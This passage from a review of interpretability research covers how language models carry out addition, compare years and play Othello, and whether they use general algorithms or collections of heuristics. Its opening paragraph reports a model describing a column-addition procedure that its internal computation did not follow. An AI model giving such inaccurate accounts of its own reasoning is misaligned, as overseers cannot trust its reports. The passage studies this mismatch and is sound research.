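Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had worked out 36 + 59. Its output described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The researchers found that the model used the same features to produce its answer in that conversation as it did when given the sum alone, and they found no sign of the procedure it had described. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process.

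The explanation is partly right, since the model does combine 6 and 9 to get a last digit of 5. But the graph doesn't show the carry or the separate addition of the tens. The graph leaves out part of the computation, so a carry could in principle be hidden in the error nodes or in the choice of where to attend. Even if it were, the explanation would still be inaccurate, because it doesn't mention the rough estimate, on which the answer clearly depends.

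### The same properties in Llama's neurons

Arora and colleagues repeated the addition study in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without a transcoder. For each neuron, they computed an attribution score, which estimates how much the neuron contributed to the logits of the model's five most likely tokens. They then used AUROC to measure how well this score separates sums with a given property from other sums. AUROC is the probability that a random sum with the property has a higher score than a random sum without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and values close to 0 are as informative as values close to 1.

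For every possible last digit, at least one neuron reached 0.9 or more. Neurons for the tens digit were also common but noisier, and the researchers suspect that they approximate the size of the sum. This split between last digit and approximate size is close to the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But the study tested only properties of the sum, so it doesn't show whether Llama has neurons that act like the lookup features. The best candidate in the earlier work is neuron 17/1463 in Llama3-8B, which fires when both operands leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. That condition covers four of the 100 pairs of last digits.

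Arora and colleagues also searched for neurons that respond to the remainder after division by each number from 2 to 9. They found one neuron that distinguishes odd from even sums and one in the last layer that responds to divisibility by 5. For division by 3, 7 and 9, every neuron performed close to chance.

Naganna and colleagues, by contrast, counted 596 cases in which a Llama-3-8B addition neuron matched a remainder of the result. The difference may come from how strict the tests are. A neuron that fires only for sums ending in 6 or 8 would score about 0.63 in the matching procedure and be labeled "even result", but its AUROC for even sums would be 0.70, below the 0.8 that Arora and colleagues require. Many of the remainder neurons in addition may therefore respond to a few last digits without computing a remainder.

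Like the older result labels, though, the attribution score depends partly on a neuron's output vector, so a high AUROC doesn't prove that the neuron's activation tracks the digit.

Unlike most work on arithmetic neurons, this study can also draw on descriptions of what the same neurons do in general text. Another language model wrote the descriptions automatically:

| Neuron | Property of the sum | AUROC | Automatic description |
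|---|---|---|---|
| 28/10436 | ends in 7 | 0.990 | years such as 2017 and 1797 |
| 24/8034 | tens digit 6 | 0.882 | history, notably Lyndon B. Johnson |
| 21/10677 | ends in 1 | 0.999 | the word "and" before lists |

The first description fits the neuron's role in sums, and so does the second, since Johnson was president of the United States in the 1960s. The third has nothing to do with a final 1. Either the neuron has several unrelated functions or the description is poor. Most descriptions didn't mention digits, so a researcher who relied on them would have missed most of these neurons.

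### How many neurons, and how readable?

Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons were enough to explain how a language model handles subject–verb agreement. Mean-ablating the rest left the model's preference for the right verb nearly unchanged, and ablating only those neurons removed it almost completely. An equally accurate circuit of sparse autoencoder features was no smaller, even though the comparison favored the autoencoder circuits by allowing them to include the reconstruction error as an extra component.

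This seems to contradict Ameisen and colleagues, who found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons in accuracy and interpretability, but the two studies tested neurons differently. Ameisen and colleagues kept the neurons with the highest activations and set the others to zero. Arora and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, and compared them with autoencoders rather than transcoders. They also needed a better attribution method for neurons to match autoencoders, since neurons did somewhat worse with the standard one.

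A small circuit can still be hard to understand. Arora and colleagues traced how Llama names the capital of the state that contains Dallas and found 257 neurons that mattered. They picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

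*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) separates readable from unreadable neurons more sharply. Balogh examined all 3,072 neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, an older model with 124 million parameters, using 512,000 tokens of encyclopedia text, and could name the functions of only 27. Five of these push the output towards common words such as "the" and "in", and another detects paragraph boundaries. Balogh classifies the other neurons, about 3,040, as entangled. No earlier layer had a comparable group of readable neurons.

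This single-author preprint studied one layer of one small model and didn't test whether a sparse autoencoder could explain the remaining neurons. Setting 20 of the named neurons to zero increased perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by just 2.1 per cent. Comparing this with the effect of zeroing 20 other neurons would help interpret it. The study's results are also weak evidence about arithmetic, because a neuron that responds clearly to sums between 150 and 180 could easily look entangled in encyclopedia articles.

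Attribution scores can mislead studies of arithmetic by giving high ranks to neurons that are not specific to the task. When Balogh ranked neurons by their estimated influence on factual answers, the same few came up for nearly every fact. Zeroing the top 20 for a given fact raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average, so those neurons were not storing the fact. Arora and colleagues had a similar problem and manually excluded 12 neurons that were active on every task. Activation patching is less prone to this error because it compares two problems and passes over neurons that are equally active on both.

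### What a dictionary can get wrong

A transcoder only approximates the model. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent, and the error nodes that fill the gap have no interpretation. With the error nodes included, the graph reproduces the model's output exactly, but not necessarily by the same steps. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose the published examples from the successes.

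Error nodes at least show where an explanation is incomplete, and researchers can test it by intervening on the original model. Ameisen and colleagues found that a larger dictionary reduced the error and made features easier to interpret. In their tests, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. But when they made the same change in the transcoder version and in the original model, the effects increasingly differed over successive layers.

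The choice of dictionary creates a different problem. Arora and colleagues describe feature splitting, in which one general feature breaks into several narrower ones. The penalty on activity can encourage this. A dictionary could describe a sum of 95 with two features, "near 92" and "ends in 5", but using a single feature for 95 would reduce activity. A feature for a specific number may then reflect the penalty as much as the model. Cross-layer transcoders can also merge steps. In one example about capital cities, an ordinary transcoder showed a seven-step chain through features for Copenhagen, and the cross-layer version collapsed that chain into first-layer features.

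Different dictionaries, and neurons with no dictionary at all, lead to similar results, which is the best reply to this objection. Ameisen and colleagues found the same structure for addition, though less clearly, in an 18-layer model with its own transcoder. But they concede that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation, and that some of the less important, roughly periodic features could be artefacts.

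### Findings that hold for both units

Llama's neurons and Claude 3.5 Haiku's features both separate size from the last digit, and in both models the last digit is the cleaner signal. Both kinds of unit also show properties of the operands first and properties of the result later. Neither kind reveals an early component that holds the complete answer. Almost none of Haiku's features represent the full sum until the last few layers, and very few of Llama's neurons respond to one exact result.

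The number of heuristics and the share of each type are much less reliable. Splitting one feature into five changes these figures without changing the model, just as changing the matching threshold does when the units are neurons.

Whether the model contains an addition table also depends partly on how one divides up its activations. For the last digit, a transcoder may have a separate feature for 6 + 9, while someone studying neurons would fit a smooth wave of period 10. Ameisen and colleagues regard their features as broadly compatible with the helix account, with the last-digit and rough-size paths as high- and low-precision versions of the same method. The one exception they note is features for numbers that begin with 9 or 95, which don't fit a description in terms of waves.

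## Similar neurons in year comparison and board games

In tasks other than arithmetic, researchers have also found neurons that each push the output only partway towards an answer. The first detailed example came from a much smaller model, a year before the work on heuristic neurons.

### Years after 1732

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The next token should be a two-digit number above 32. In 10,000 such sentences, the total probability of valid years exceeded that of invalid ones by 81.7 percentage points on average.

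To find the circuit, they used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one component passes to another without changing its other connections. They took the replacement activations from sentences with a start year ending in 01, which makes nearly every later year look valid.

The circuit resembles the one for arithmetic in Llama3-8B. A few attention heads copy the start year to the final position, where the last four of the model's twelve MLP layers do most of the comparison. When only this circuit received the real start year, the model kept 89.5 per cent of its original score. When everything except the circuit received it, the score fell to −36.6 points, which means the model favoured invalid years.

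Patching most of the 3,072 neurons in the second-to-last MLP layer had almost no effect. Among the ten most important, one raises the logits of late years whatever the start year is, and another lowers the logits of all years when the start year is near the end of the century. Hanna and colleagues explain that no single neuron can compute "greater than" because a neuron's activation only scales its fixed output vector, whereas the set of valid years changes with the start year.

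A sum of neurons doesn't have this limit. As an invented example, take nine neurons with thresholds at 10, 20 and so on up to 90. Each fires if the start year has reached its threshold, and then lowers the logit of every year up to that threshold by 1. For a start year of 32, three of them fire:

| Candidate years | Thresholds of the neurons that lower them | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|
| 02 to 10 | 10, 20, 30 | −3 |
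| 11 to 20 | 20, 30 | −2 |
| 21 to 30 | 30 | −1 |
| 31 to 99 | none | 0 |

This is a rough "greater than" that fails to separate 31 and 32 from the valid years. With a threshold at every year, it would be exact. GPT-2's neurons are less regular, but the summed output of the top ten forms an imperfect "greater than", and summing the top 100 or 200 gives a sharper one.

Any later year is a correct answer in year comparison, whereas an addition problem has only one. A model can therefore prefer 1750 to 1740 without making a mistake, provided both are later than the starting year, but confusing 158 with 168 makes a sum wrong.

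Hanna and colleagues also looked for ordered representations of numbers. A two-dimensional plot of the vectors entering the late MLP layers shows the start years in clockwise order, but removing the plotted dimensions hardly affected performance. Removing all the information about the year that a linear method could extract from the attention heads' output lowered the score only from 81.7 to 64.7 points.

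### Where the comparison circuit carries over

The circuit found for "lasted from" also works for some other prompts. The table shows how much of the model's performance remained when Hanna and colleagues ablated everything outside the circuit.

| Prompt (YY stands for two digits) | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| "… started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | 98.8% |
| "The price of that … ranges from $ 17YY to $ 17" | 88.9% |
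| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | 67.8% |

For the number sequence, adding one more MLP layer and two attention heads raised the figure to 90.3 per cent.

The model also uses the circuit where it shouldn't. Given "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", it predicts years after YY, although the start year must be earlier. For "17YY is smaller than 17", which the circuit could answer, the model relies on other components and always repeats YY. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism between memorisation and generalisation. They can't rule out that the MLP layers work as a lookup table that stores a list of later years for each start year.

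### Rules on an Othello board

In the game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A legal move traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then become the player's.

OthelloGPT is a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters that learned to predict legal moves from lists of random legal moves, such as "C3, C4, D5". Its training data contained no rules or boards, yet only about one in 10,000 of its top predictions is illegal.

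OthelloGPT became well known because researchers could read the board from its internal vectors. Nanda recounts in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that this at first seemed to require non-linear probes. Linear probes worked once they had to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's, instead of black from white. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that these probes are over 99 per cent accurate from the end of layer four. Changing the vectors along the probes' directions also changed the moves the model predicted.

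The forum post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (jylin04, Karvonen and colleagues, 2024) examined how the model works out the board and then the legal moves. One early neuron follows a rule about a single row. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, it pushes the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "opponent's". The rule doesn't depend on who owned B4 and C4, so the neuron sometimes fires when it shouldn't. The model then takes longer to settle those squares, but later layers correct the errors.

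For legal moves, the researchers looked for neurons that fire when any of several lines of discs makes a particular square playable. They found 610 that matched such a description almost perfectly, with an F1 score above 0.99 over 60,000 positions. By their count, 1,036 lines can make a move legal. Neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2 per cent of these lines, or 90.6 per cent when the F1 threshold was lowered to 0.9. The count appears to include 76 lines for the four centre squares, which are occupied from the start. Without those lines, coverage would be about 81 and 98 per cent respectively.

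These neurons combine differently from the ones in arithmetic. A single matching line makes a move legal, so one correct neuron can be enough to show that the move is legal, whereas in arithmetic the model needs several heuristics that point to the same answer.

### Testing the Othello rules

When jylin04 and colleagues ablated the line-detecting neurons in layers 3 to 6, the probability of the corresponding move fell by an average of 1.5 per cent, while the probabilities for other squares hardly changed. Ablation in the last layer instead raised the probability of the move by an average of 15 per cent. They suggest that this layer evens out the probabilities, because every legal move was equally likely in the training games.

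Singh and colleagues used decision trees to automate the search for rules. Each tree predicts a neuron's activation from a series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. Trees limited to four questions per prediction explained more than 70 per cent of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5.

They then tested the rules on all 60 playable squares. For each square, they zeroed the neurons whose rules matched one particular line. The move's probability fell by 5.7 percentage points in positions where that line made the move legal and by 3.1 points in positions where a different line did. It fell by more than nine tenths in 28.7 per cent of the first group and 9.4 per cent of the second.

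This test avoids a weakness of the result labels in arithmetic. Both groups of positions concern the same move, so the neurons' fixed output vectors can't explain the difference. The neurons must respond to the line itself. But most moves kept much of their probability, so Singh and colleagues infer that other mechanisms also contribute. They mention a circuit for flipping discs that doesn't follow local rules.

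### How local rules can produce a readable board

Later work has added to the evidence that the board can be decoded from these models. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and report recovering the board layout without supervision with up to 99 per cent accuracy. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats OthelloGPT as having learned an internal model of the rules and the board.

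A linear probe can read the board correctly even if a bag of heuristics computed it, because the probe reads only the total of what earlier components have written. Suppose one rule adds 2 to the direction for "D4 is the opponent's", another adds 1, and a third wrongly subtracts 0.5. The probe reads D4 correctly from the total of 2.5, just as it would if a single exact procedure had written that value. The researchers saw signs of such a sum in OthelloGPT, where the apparent owner of a square often shifts back and forth between layers before it settles.

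The model's architecture may also leave little room for a step-by-step method. A person would update the board after each move, which takes up to 60 sequential steps, but the model has only eight layers. A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* pointed out that the model can't simply reuse the board from the previous move, because it finishes the boards for all moves at about the same layer. The finished board for move 19 therefore comes too late to help with the board for move 20. One of the researchers replied that many rules working in parallel may be close to the best solution for this architecture.

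### Good predictions and poor transfer

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what a model has learned without looking inside it. If a model uses the Othello board, it should learn new tasks about the board from few examples and treat identical boards alike. They tested this in three steps:

1. Train a model to predict the next move.
2. Give each board a random label of 0 or 1, and fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 labelled examples. Repeat this with 100 sets of labels.
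3. Check whether the copies give the same label to different move orders that lead to the same board, and different labels to different boards.

On their scale, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The table compares a transformer trained on Othello with one that started the labelling task from random weights.

| Measure | Random start | Trained on Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Same board, same label | 0.708 | 0.703 |
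| Different boards, different labels | 0.843 | 0.624 |

The trained model's top prediction was legal 99.9 per cent of the time, but training didn't improve either score. The model had the most trouble separating boards that allow the same moves. Its second score was 0.458 for these boards and 0.625 for boards that allow different moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model groups boards by their legal moves, and they cite the studies of heuristics in Othello and arithmetic as support.

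Random labels are a hard test, though, because two nearly identical boards can have opposite labels, and the test used only openings of up to ten moves. The model's vectors may also contain the order of moves as well as the board, and a copy fine-tuned on 100 examples could rely on either. Training on Othello helped considerably on more natural questions, for example raising accuracy at judging which colour had more discs from 75.4 to 95.6 per cent.

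Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. The model predicted positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$ under Newton's law. To see which law the predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits the data. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. The same search found Newton's law in all five samples when the predictions came from a simple method with access to the true masses and positions.

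The paper interprets this as a set of task-specific heuristics that fail to generalise. The predictions clearly don't follow Newton's law, but the formulas are weak evidence of five separate heuristics. Symbolic regression returns a formula even when the predictions are mostly noise, and different samples of noise would also give different formulas.

### Two ways to predict an orbit

In a reply, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure partly to how the model received its data. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens with random initial vectors, so neighbouring positions began as unrelated symbols. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, the best linear direction recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only 0.86. Without an accurate representation of position, the model could hardly compute distances or forces.

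Liu and colleagues gave a transformer continuous coordinates instead, with some noise during training to make it robust to its own errors. What it learned then depended on how much of the orbit it could see:

| Positions visible | Fit for the shape of the ellipse ($R^2$) | Fit for the force ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

When given 100 positions, the model seems to fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler might have done, but when given two, it seems to compute the force, as Newton would. The ellipse model made better long-range predictions.

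These figures come from linear probes, so they don't show whether the models use the quantities or would pass the transfer tests. But they weaken the inference that a model that hasn't learned Newton's law must have learned a bag of heuristics. An ellipse is also a compact general rule, though not the one the researchers were looking for. Similarly, a model that doesn't add by columns might use another general method.

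### Finite boards and unlimited numbers

Nikankin and colleagues write that memorisation might be enough for a limited set of problems, while an algorithm extends to new ones. Othello is limited in this sense. A neuron for each of the 1,036 lines would be enough to determine whether any move on a known board is legal, so a more general method would add nothing. On a 10-by-10 board, the same count gives 2,256 lines, and the original neurons would miss more than half of them.

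Unlike the squares on a game board, whole numbers are unlimited. If a model had perfect neurons for every remainder in Nikankin and colleagues' modulo type, they would distinguish all numbers below 360,360. But 360,361 leaves the same remainders as 1, so the model would need another rule to distinguish them. Adding ranges or remainders would raise this limit but not remove it, because a finite set of yes-or-no rules can distinguish only finitely many cases.

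The arithmetic experiments never reach such a limit, because local rules could cover every addition with operands up to 300. The contrast with Othello therefore applies more to addition in general than to the problems Llama3-8B was tested on.

A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* used an idea from the theory of computation to judge when a set of rules counts as an algorithm. A circuit of fixed size accepts inputs of only one size, so no single circuit can add numbers of every length. The circuits can still count as one algorithm if a short description generates the right circuit for each size. By this standard, a long list of local rules could be an algorithm carried out in parallel. One sentence about trapping discs generates all 1,036 lines in Othello. A similar description of Llama's arithmetic neurons would have to generate their ranges, remainders and digit patterns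 for larger numbers too.

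## Does the evidence rule out a general algorithm?

No one has yet found a short rule that would generate Llama's arithmetic neurons for numbers of any size. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that there is no general algorithm, and that language models do arithmetic with "neither robust algorithms nor memorization". But Kantamneni and Tegmark studied two of the same models and concluded that language models "naturally learn to implement complex mathematical algorithms".

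The argument against a general algorithm has four premises:

1. The neurons that matter most for arithmetic respond to simple numerical patterns.
2. In combination, these neurons explain most of the correct answers.
3. A model that ran a general algorithm would not look like this.
4. Arithmetic is representative of other reasoning.

Nikankin and colleagues tested the premises about patterns and correct answers. They didn't test the premise that a model with a general algorithm would look different, and the argument fails if that premise is false.

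### Patterns and correct answers

The labels are the weakest part of the evidence for simple patterns. The matching procedure gives a digit label to a neuron whose activation just rises and falls with a period of 10, so a labelled neuron need not follow a rule about digits. But Arora and colleagues found neurons for last digits and even results with a different method, and so did *Modular Arithmetic*. So the patterns are real if "simple pattern" includes waves. Including waves makes the premise easier to defend but less useful as evidence against a general algorithm, since the Clock also consists of waves.

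The neurons might calculate the answer, or they might only turn an answer the model has already worked out into a token. In Llama3-8B, probes can't recover the answer before about layer 16, where the selected neurons begin, so much of the calculation probably happens from that layer on. Some neurons in those layers could calculate the answer while later ones turn it into a token, as Kantamneni and Tegmark propose for GPT-J. The knock-outs show that correct answers depend on the labelled neurons, but not which of these jobs each neuron does.

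### An exact adder made of simple neurons

Simple parts can together carry out an exact procedure. Computers add with logic gates, each of which responds to a pattern in two or three bits. *SuperNeuroMAT* (2026) describes the same kind of adder built from artificial neurons that either fire or do not. The adder uses 293 neurons to add two eight-bit numbers, each from 0 to 255.

The operands enter in binary. At each position, three neurons receive one bit from each operand and the carry from the previous position. Each of the three has a different threshold and fires if the number of ones among these inputs exceeds it:

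| Ones among the inputs | Neurons that fire | Digit of the result | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | threshold 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | thresholds 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | all three | 1 | 1 |

The neuron with threshold 1 therefore represents the carry, and it feeds the three neurons at the next position.

If a researcher plotted this adder's neurons against both operands, as Nikankin and colleagues did for Llama, the carry neuron at the last position would look like a range neuron, because it fires for every sum of 256 or more. The output for the lowest bit would look like a modulo neuron, because it fires for odd sums. The output for the bit worth 128 fires for sums from 128 to 255 and again from 384 up. The plots would show ranges and remainders but nothing that looks like addition.

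A knock-out wouldn't reveal the adder either. Silencing the output for the lowest bit would make every odd sum one too low and leave every even sum correct. By the standard used for the knock-outs in Llama3-8B, this would be a perfect result for the heuristic "odd result". Even the adder's final step has no fixed order. For 226 + 68, the outputs stand for 256, 32, 4 and 2, which add up to 294 in any order.

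The network is an adder because of its wiring. The same three neurons appear at every position, and each position passes a carry to the next. Nobody has found such wiring in Llama, but that is weak evidence for a bag of heuristics, because Nikankin and colleagues didn't trace which neurons supply which others. Llama's errors are stronger evidence. An adder doesn't make mistakes, whereas Llama3-8B gets 3 per cent of additions and 16 per cent of multiplications wrong. How much these errors matter depends on what counts as an algorithm.

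### Exactness

If an algorithm has to be right on every input, Llama3-8B doesn't have one for arithmetic. GPT-J doesn't either. It provides the best evidence for the Clock algorithm, but it solved only 80.5 per cent of sums with operands below 100.

Exactness doesn't help to choose between the Clock and heuristic accounts. The Clock is mathematically exact, at least until its circles repeat, and a complete set of accurate heuristics would also be exact within a limited range. Real networks are less accurate than either. People also make mistakes in column addition, and we don't usually conclude that they are using another method.

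The Clock may also work for fewer numbers than its formula allows. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the main direction in GPT-J's number vectors jumps at 100, which implies that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. They tested the Clock only on operands from 0 to 99. If GPT-J needs a second version for larger numbers, its method is less general than one that uses the same circles for all numbers.

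### Reuse

An algorithm could instead be defined as a procedure that a model uses for many different inputs. The Clock fits this definition well because one formula covers every pair of operands. In a bag of heuristics, each problem relies on the neurons whose patterns it fits.

The best evidence of reuse comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild*, which searched layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B separately for the neurons involved in each task. It found 28 for sums, 16 for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All the neurons for months and weekdays, and all but one of those for hours, were among the 28 for sums. If the model used a separate collection of rules for each task, the neurons would be unlikely to overlap so completely.

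The reuse has limits, though. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 82 per cent of questions about months that involved adding at most 12. But it couldn't do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24, even though counting months involves arithmetic modulo 12. The researchers also didn't test questions that require subtraction, such as which month comes four months before July.

The measured overlap between the neurons a model uses for addition and subtraction depends on how one selects them. *Modular Arithmetic* compared the 100 neurons per layer that best separated different digits in each operation, and found an overlap of 19 per cent for the units, 9 per cent for the tens and 20 per cent for the hundreds. When neurons are chosen by patching, two operations share about 70 per cent of them. The first method measures sensitivity to a digit and the second measures influence on the answer, so neither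 result settles whether the operations share a procedure.

### A short description that predicts errors

The most useful criterion may be whether a brief description of the procedure lets one predict where the model will fail. A few lines can describe an algorithm that covers every problem, whereas a table of answers needs an entry for each one. A description that also predicts mistakes is more likely to match what the model does, because every correct method predicts the same right answers.

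Neither account gives a short explanation of how the neurons add. The formulas that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to GPT-J's neurons contain about 124,000 constants, so a table of all 10,000 sums would be shorter. The helix is compact, but it doesn't describe how the model gets from the operands to the answer.

The bag-of-heuristics explanation requires an even less regular list of thousands of neurons, most with one or more labels. It hasn't yet predicted particular wrong answers. The Clock explains why so many of GPT-J's errors are off by exactly 10, but it doesn't predict which sums the model will get wrong.

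### Looking one column ahead

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found a much shorter description that does predict where errors occur. It follows from the fact that language models write the leftmost digit first, whereas column addition starts on the right. In 147 + 255 = 402, a model with single-digit tokens has to write the 4, which includes a carry from the tens column, before it writes the 0 or the 2.

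They propose that models look only one column ahead:

- In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so there is a carry whatever the units are. The first digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.
- In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9. Whether there is a carry depends on the units, which the model ignores, so it has to guess between 3 and 4.

With two operands, this rule fails only when the next column adds up to exactly 9. Baeumel and colleagues tested it on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit at a time, using five sets of 100 problems with different carries. Both models had trouble with the first digit in the two sets where the tens digits added up to 9, and did well in the other three. Consistent with this, a probe used while the models were producing the first digit could read the tens digit of the result much better than the units digit, for which accuracy stayed below 24 per cent.

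The overall accuracies fit the rule less well than the paper suggests. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that a one-column lookahead should get the first digit right in 97.4 per cent of cases. They treat the 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely, with only one of them, 9, forcing the model to guess. But 9 is the most common sum, produced by 10 of the 100 pairs of digits. The model should guess wrong in half of those cases, which gives an accuracy of 95 per cent.

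| Model | Without a solved example | With one solved example |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 97.12% | 98.04% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.60% | 97.46% |

With 5,000 problems, chance would shift these figures by only about 0.3 points, so three of the four results are clearly better than the rule allows. The models probably make some use of the units, which would also explain why the probes for the units digit could do better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing. The rule predicts well which problems are hard, but it overestimates how often the models fail on them.

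Adding more numbers makes the carry harder to predict. With four operands the carry can be from 0 to 3, and 9 of the 37 possible column sums leave it uncertain. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, for example, the tens digits add up to 28, so the carry into the hundreds is 2 or 3 depending on the units digits. The models' accuracy on the first digit fell as the number of operands grew, roughly as predicted. With 8 to 11 operands they did somewhat worse than the rule, perhaps because such sums are rare in training data.

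### Longer numbers

Llama-3-8B writes up to three digits per token, so it has to compute the whole answer to 147 + 255 at once. Baeumel and colleagues could read all three digits of such answers from its internal vectors. The limit reappeared when they gave the model six-digit numbers, whose sums take two tokens. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, the hundreds digits add up to 9, and the carry that turns the first token from "222" into "223" starts in the tens. On problems like this, the model's accuracy on the last digit of the first token dropped sharply, though it stayed high when the carry started in the hundreds.

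Experiments with operands up to 300 and single-token answers never require a carry from one token to another, so they can't detect a weakness there. They also can't show that a method extends to longer numbers. On short sums, a model with an exact procedure for three digits only might produce the same results as a model with a procedure that works for any length but makes occasional errors.

An exact rule for carries is hardly longer than the one the models seem to follow. With two operands, the rule is to find the first column to the right of the digit being written that doesn't add up to 9, and to carry if that column adds up to 10 or more. Since one column in ten adds up to 9, looking $m$ columns ahead leaves the carry uncertain in one case in $10^m$. A model that guessed in those cases would get a digit right 95 per cent of the time looking one column ahead, 99.5 per cent looking two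 ahead and 99.95 per cent looking three ahead.

One can call the one-column version a heuristic, as Baeumel and colleagues do, or an algorithm that stops too early. It is short, applies to every pair of numbers and predicts where errors occur. Its only flaw is that it is not exact, and it does badly on long numbers. In a sum of two 20-digit numbers, 18 digits would depend on a carry that one column may not settle. If the model had a 95 per cent chance of getting each of these digits right and made no other errors, it would get all 18 right in about 40 per cent of cases ($0.95^{18}$).

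This is a reason to expect the models to generalise poorly to longer numbers, but the study didn't measure that directly. Baeumel and colleagues didn't control which lengths appeared in the models' training data, and Llama's surely included six-digit sums. They also left open whether larger models look further ahead.

### Digit groups and the missing carry

*Modular Arithmetic* suggests that heuristic neurons may be fragments of circuits for single digits. For example, neuron 23/2705 in Llama 3 8B fires for results from 900 to 999 and belongs to the hundreds group, while neuron 19/136 fires for even results and belongs to the units group. If so, these neurons are evidence for a structured procedure rather than an alternative to one.

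To add any two numbers correctly, though, the groups would have to exchange carries. The researchers tested whether they do by replacing the units group's activations for 347 + 231 = 578 with those for 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. If the carry came along with the last digit, the answer should change to 582. Instead, the probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582. A similar test of the tens group favoured 528 over 628. The researchers conclude that separate mechanisms probably handle the carry.

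The method may have excluded those mechanisms. The researchers chose the groups using only problems without carries, so a neuron that fires only when there is a carry had little chance of being selected. The experiment shows that the last digit can change without the carry changing, but it provides little evidence about where the carry is or whether the same neurons compute it for every column.

The results for Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit at a time, are consistent with the model looking only a short way ahead. While the model was producing the first digit of a three-digit answer, the researchers found a large group of neurons for the hundreds digit, a group for the tens digit that was large in only a few layers, and no group for the units digit.

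### If everything is a heuristic

Some researchers defend the much broader hypothesis that a neural network contains nothing but heuristics that feed into one another. Understanding a model would then mean finding its heuristics. The modest goal would be to explain a single pass through the network, and the most ambitious would be to list every heuristic in the model and explain how they combine.

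Critics called the hypothesis untestable because it fits any network, even one that runs an exact algorithm. Its defenders replied that it makes one testable claim, that people will be able to understand the pieces and how they fit together. The critics answered that this claim doesn't follow from the hypothesis, since someone can understand every logic gate in a computer and still not know what the computer is doing. The defenders hope that automated tools will help and that researchers will rarely need to follow many heuristics at once.

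They also disagreed about shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Memorised rules should work best for a shift of 13, which is by far the most common in online text. A general procedure should work best for small shifts, since a shift of 1 is the easiest to undo step by step. GPT-4 showed both effects when it wrote out its reasoning. One critic saw this as evidence of a general procedure alongside heuristics. A defender replied that the model might have a heuristic for moving one letter along that it could repeat only a limited number of times.

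Given that reply, the broad hypothesis gives little support to the case against algorithms. If a chain of heuristics can behave like a general procedure, finding heuristics in Llama is no evidence that it lacks one. The claim about arithmetic rules out an algorithm only if it also rules out certain connections between the heuristics, such as a neuron that passes a carry from one column to the next.

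### One pass or many

All the evidence from neurons concerns a single pass through the network, in which Llama3-8B has 32 layers to compute an answer. A model that writes out its working makes another pass for every token and can use what it has already written. It can start with the units, so it doesn't have to predict carries from digits it hasn't yet added. For 147 + 255, it can write that 7 + 5 is 12, then that 4 + 5 + 1 is 10, then that 1 + 2 + 1 is 4.

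Each of these steps involves two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are only 200 possible cases. A model could memorise all 200, or handle them with heuristics, and still add numbers of any length that fits in its context, provided it keeps track of its position. Writing out the steps provides the repetition that a single pass lacks. In theory, even a linear next-token predictor can carry out any efficient algorithm this way if it has learned the right intermediate steps.

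The main problem with treating short sums as representative of reasoning is that the model has to answer them in one pass. Nikankin and colleagues chose arithmetic because a model could solve it with a known algorithm, a new method or memorised answers, which makes it a good test of what happens in one pass. Similar neurons in models that compare years or play Othello suggest that the findings extend beyond sums, but those models also had to answer in one pass. A model could use a bag of heuristics in each pass and still carry out a general algorithm over many passes.

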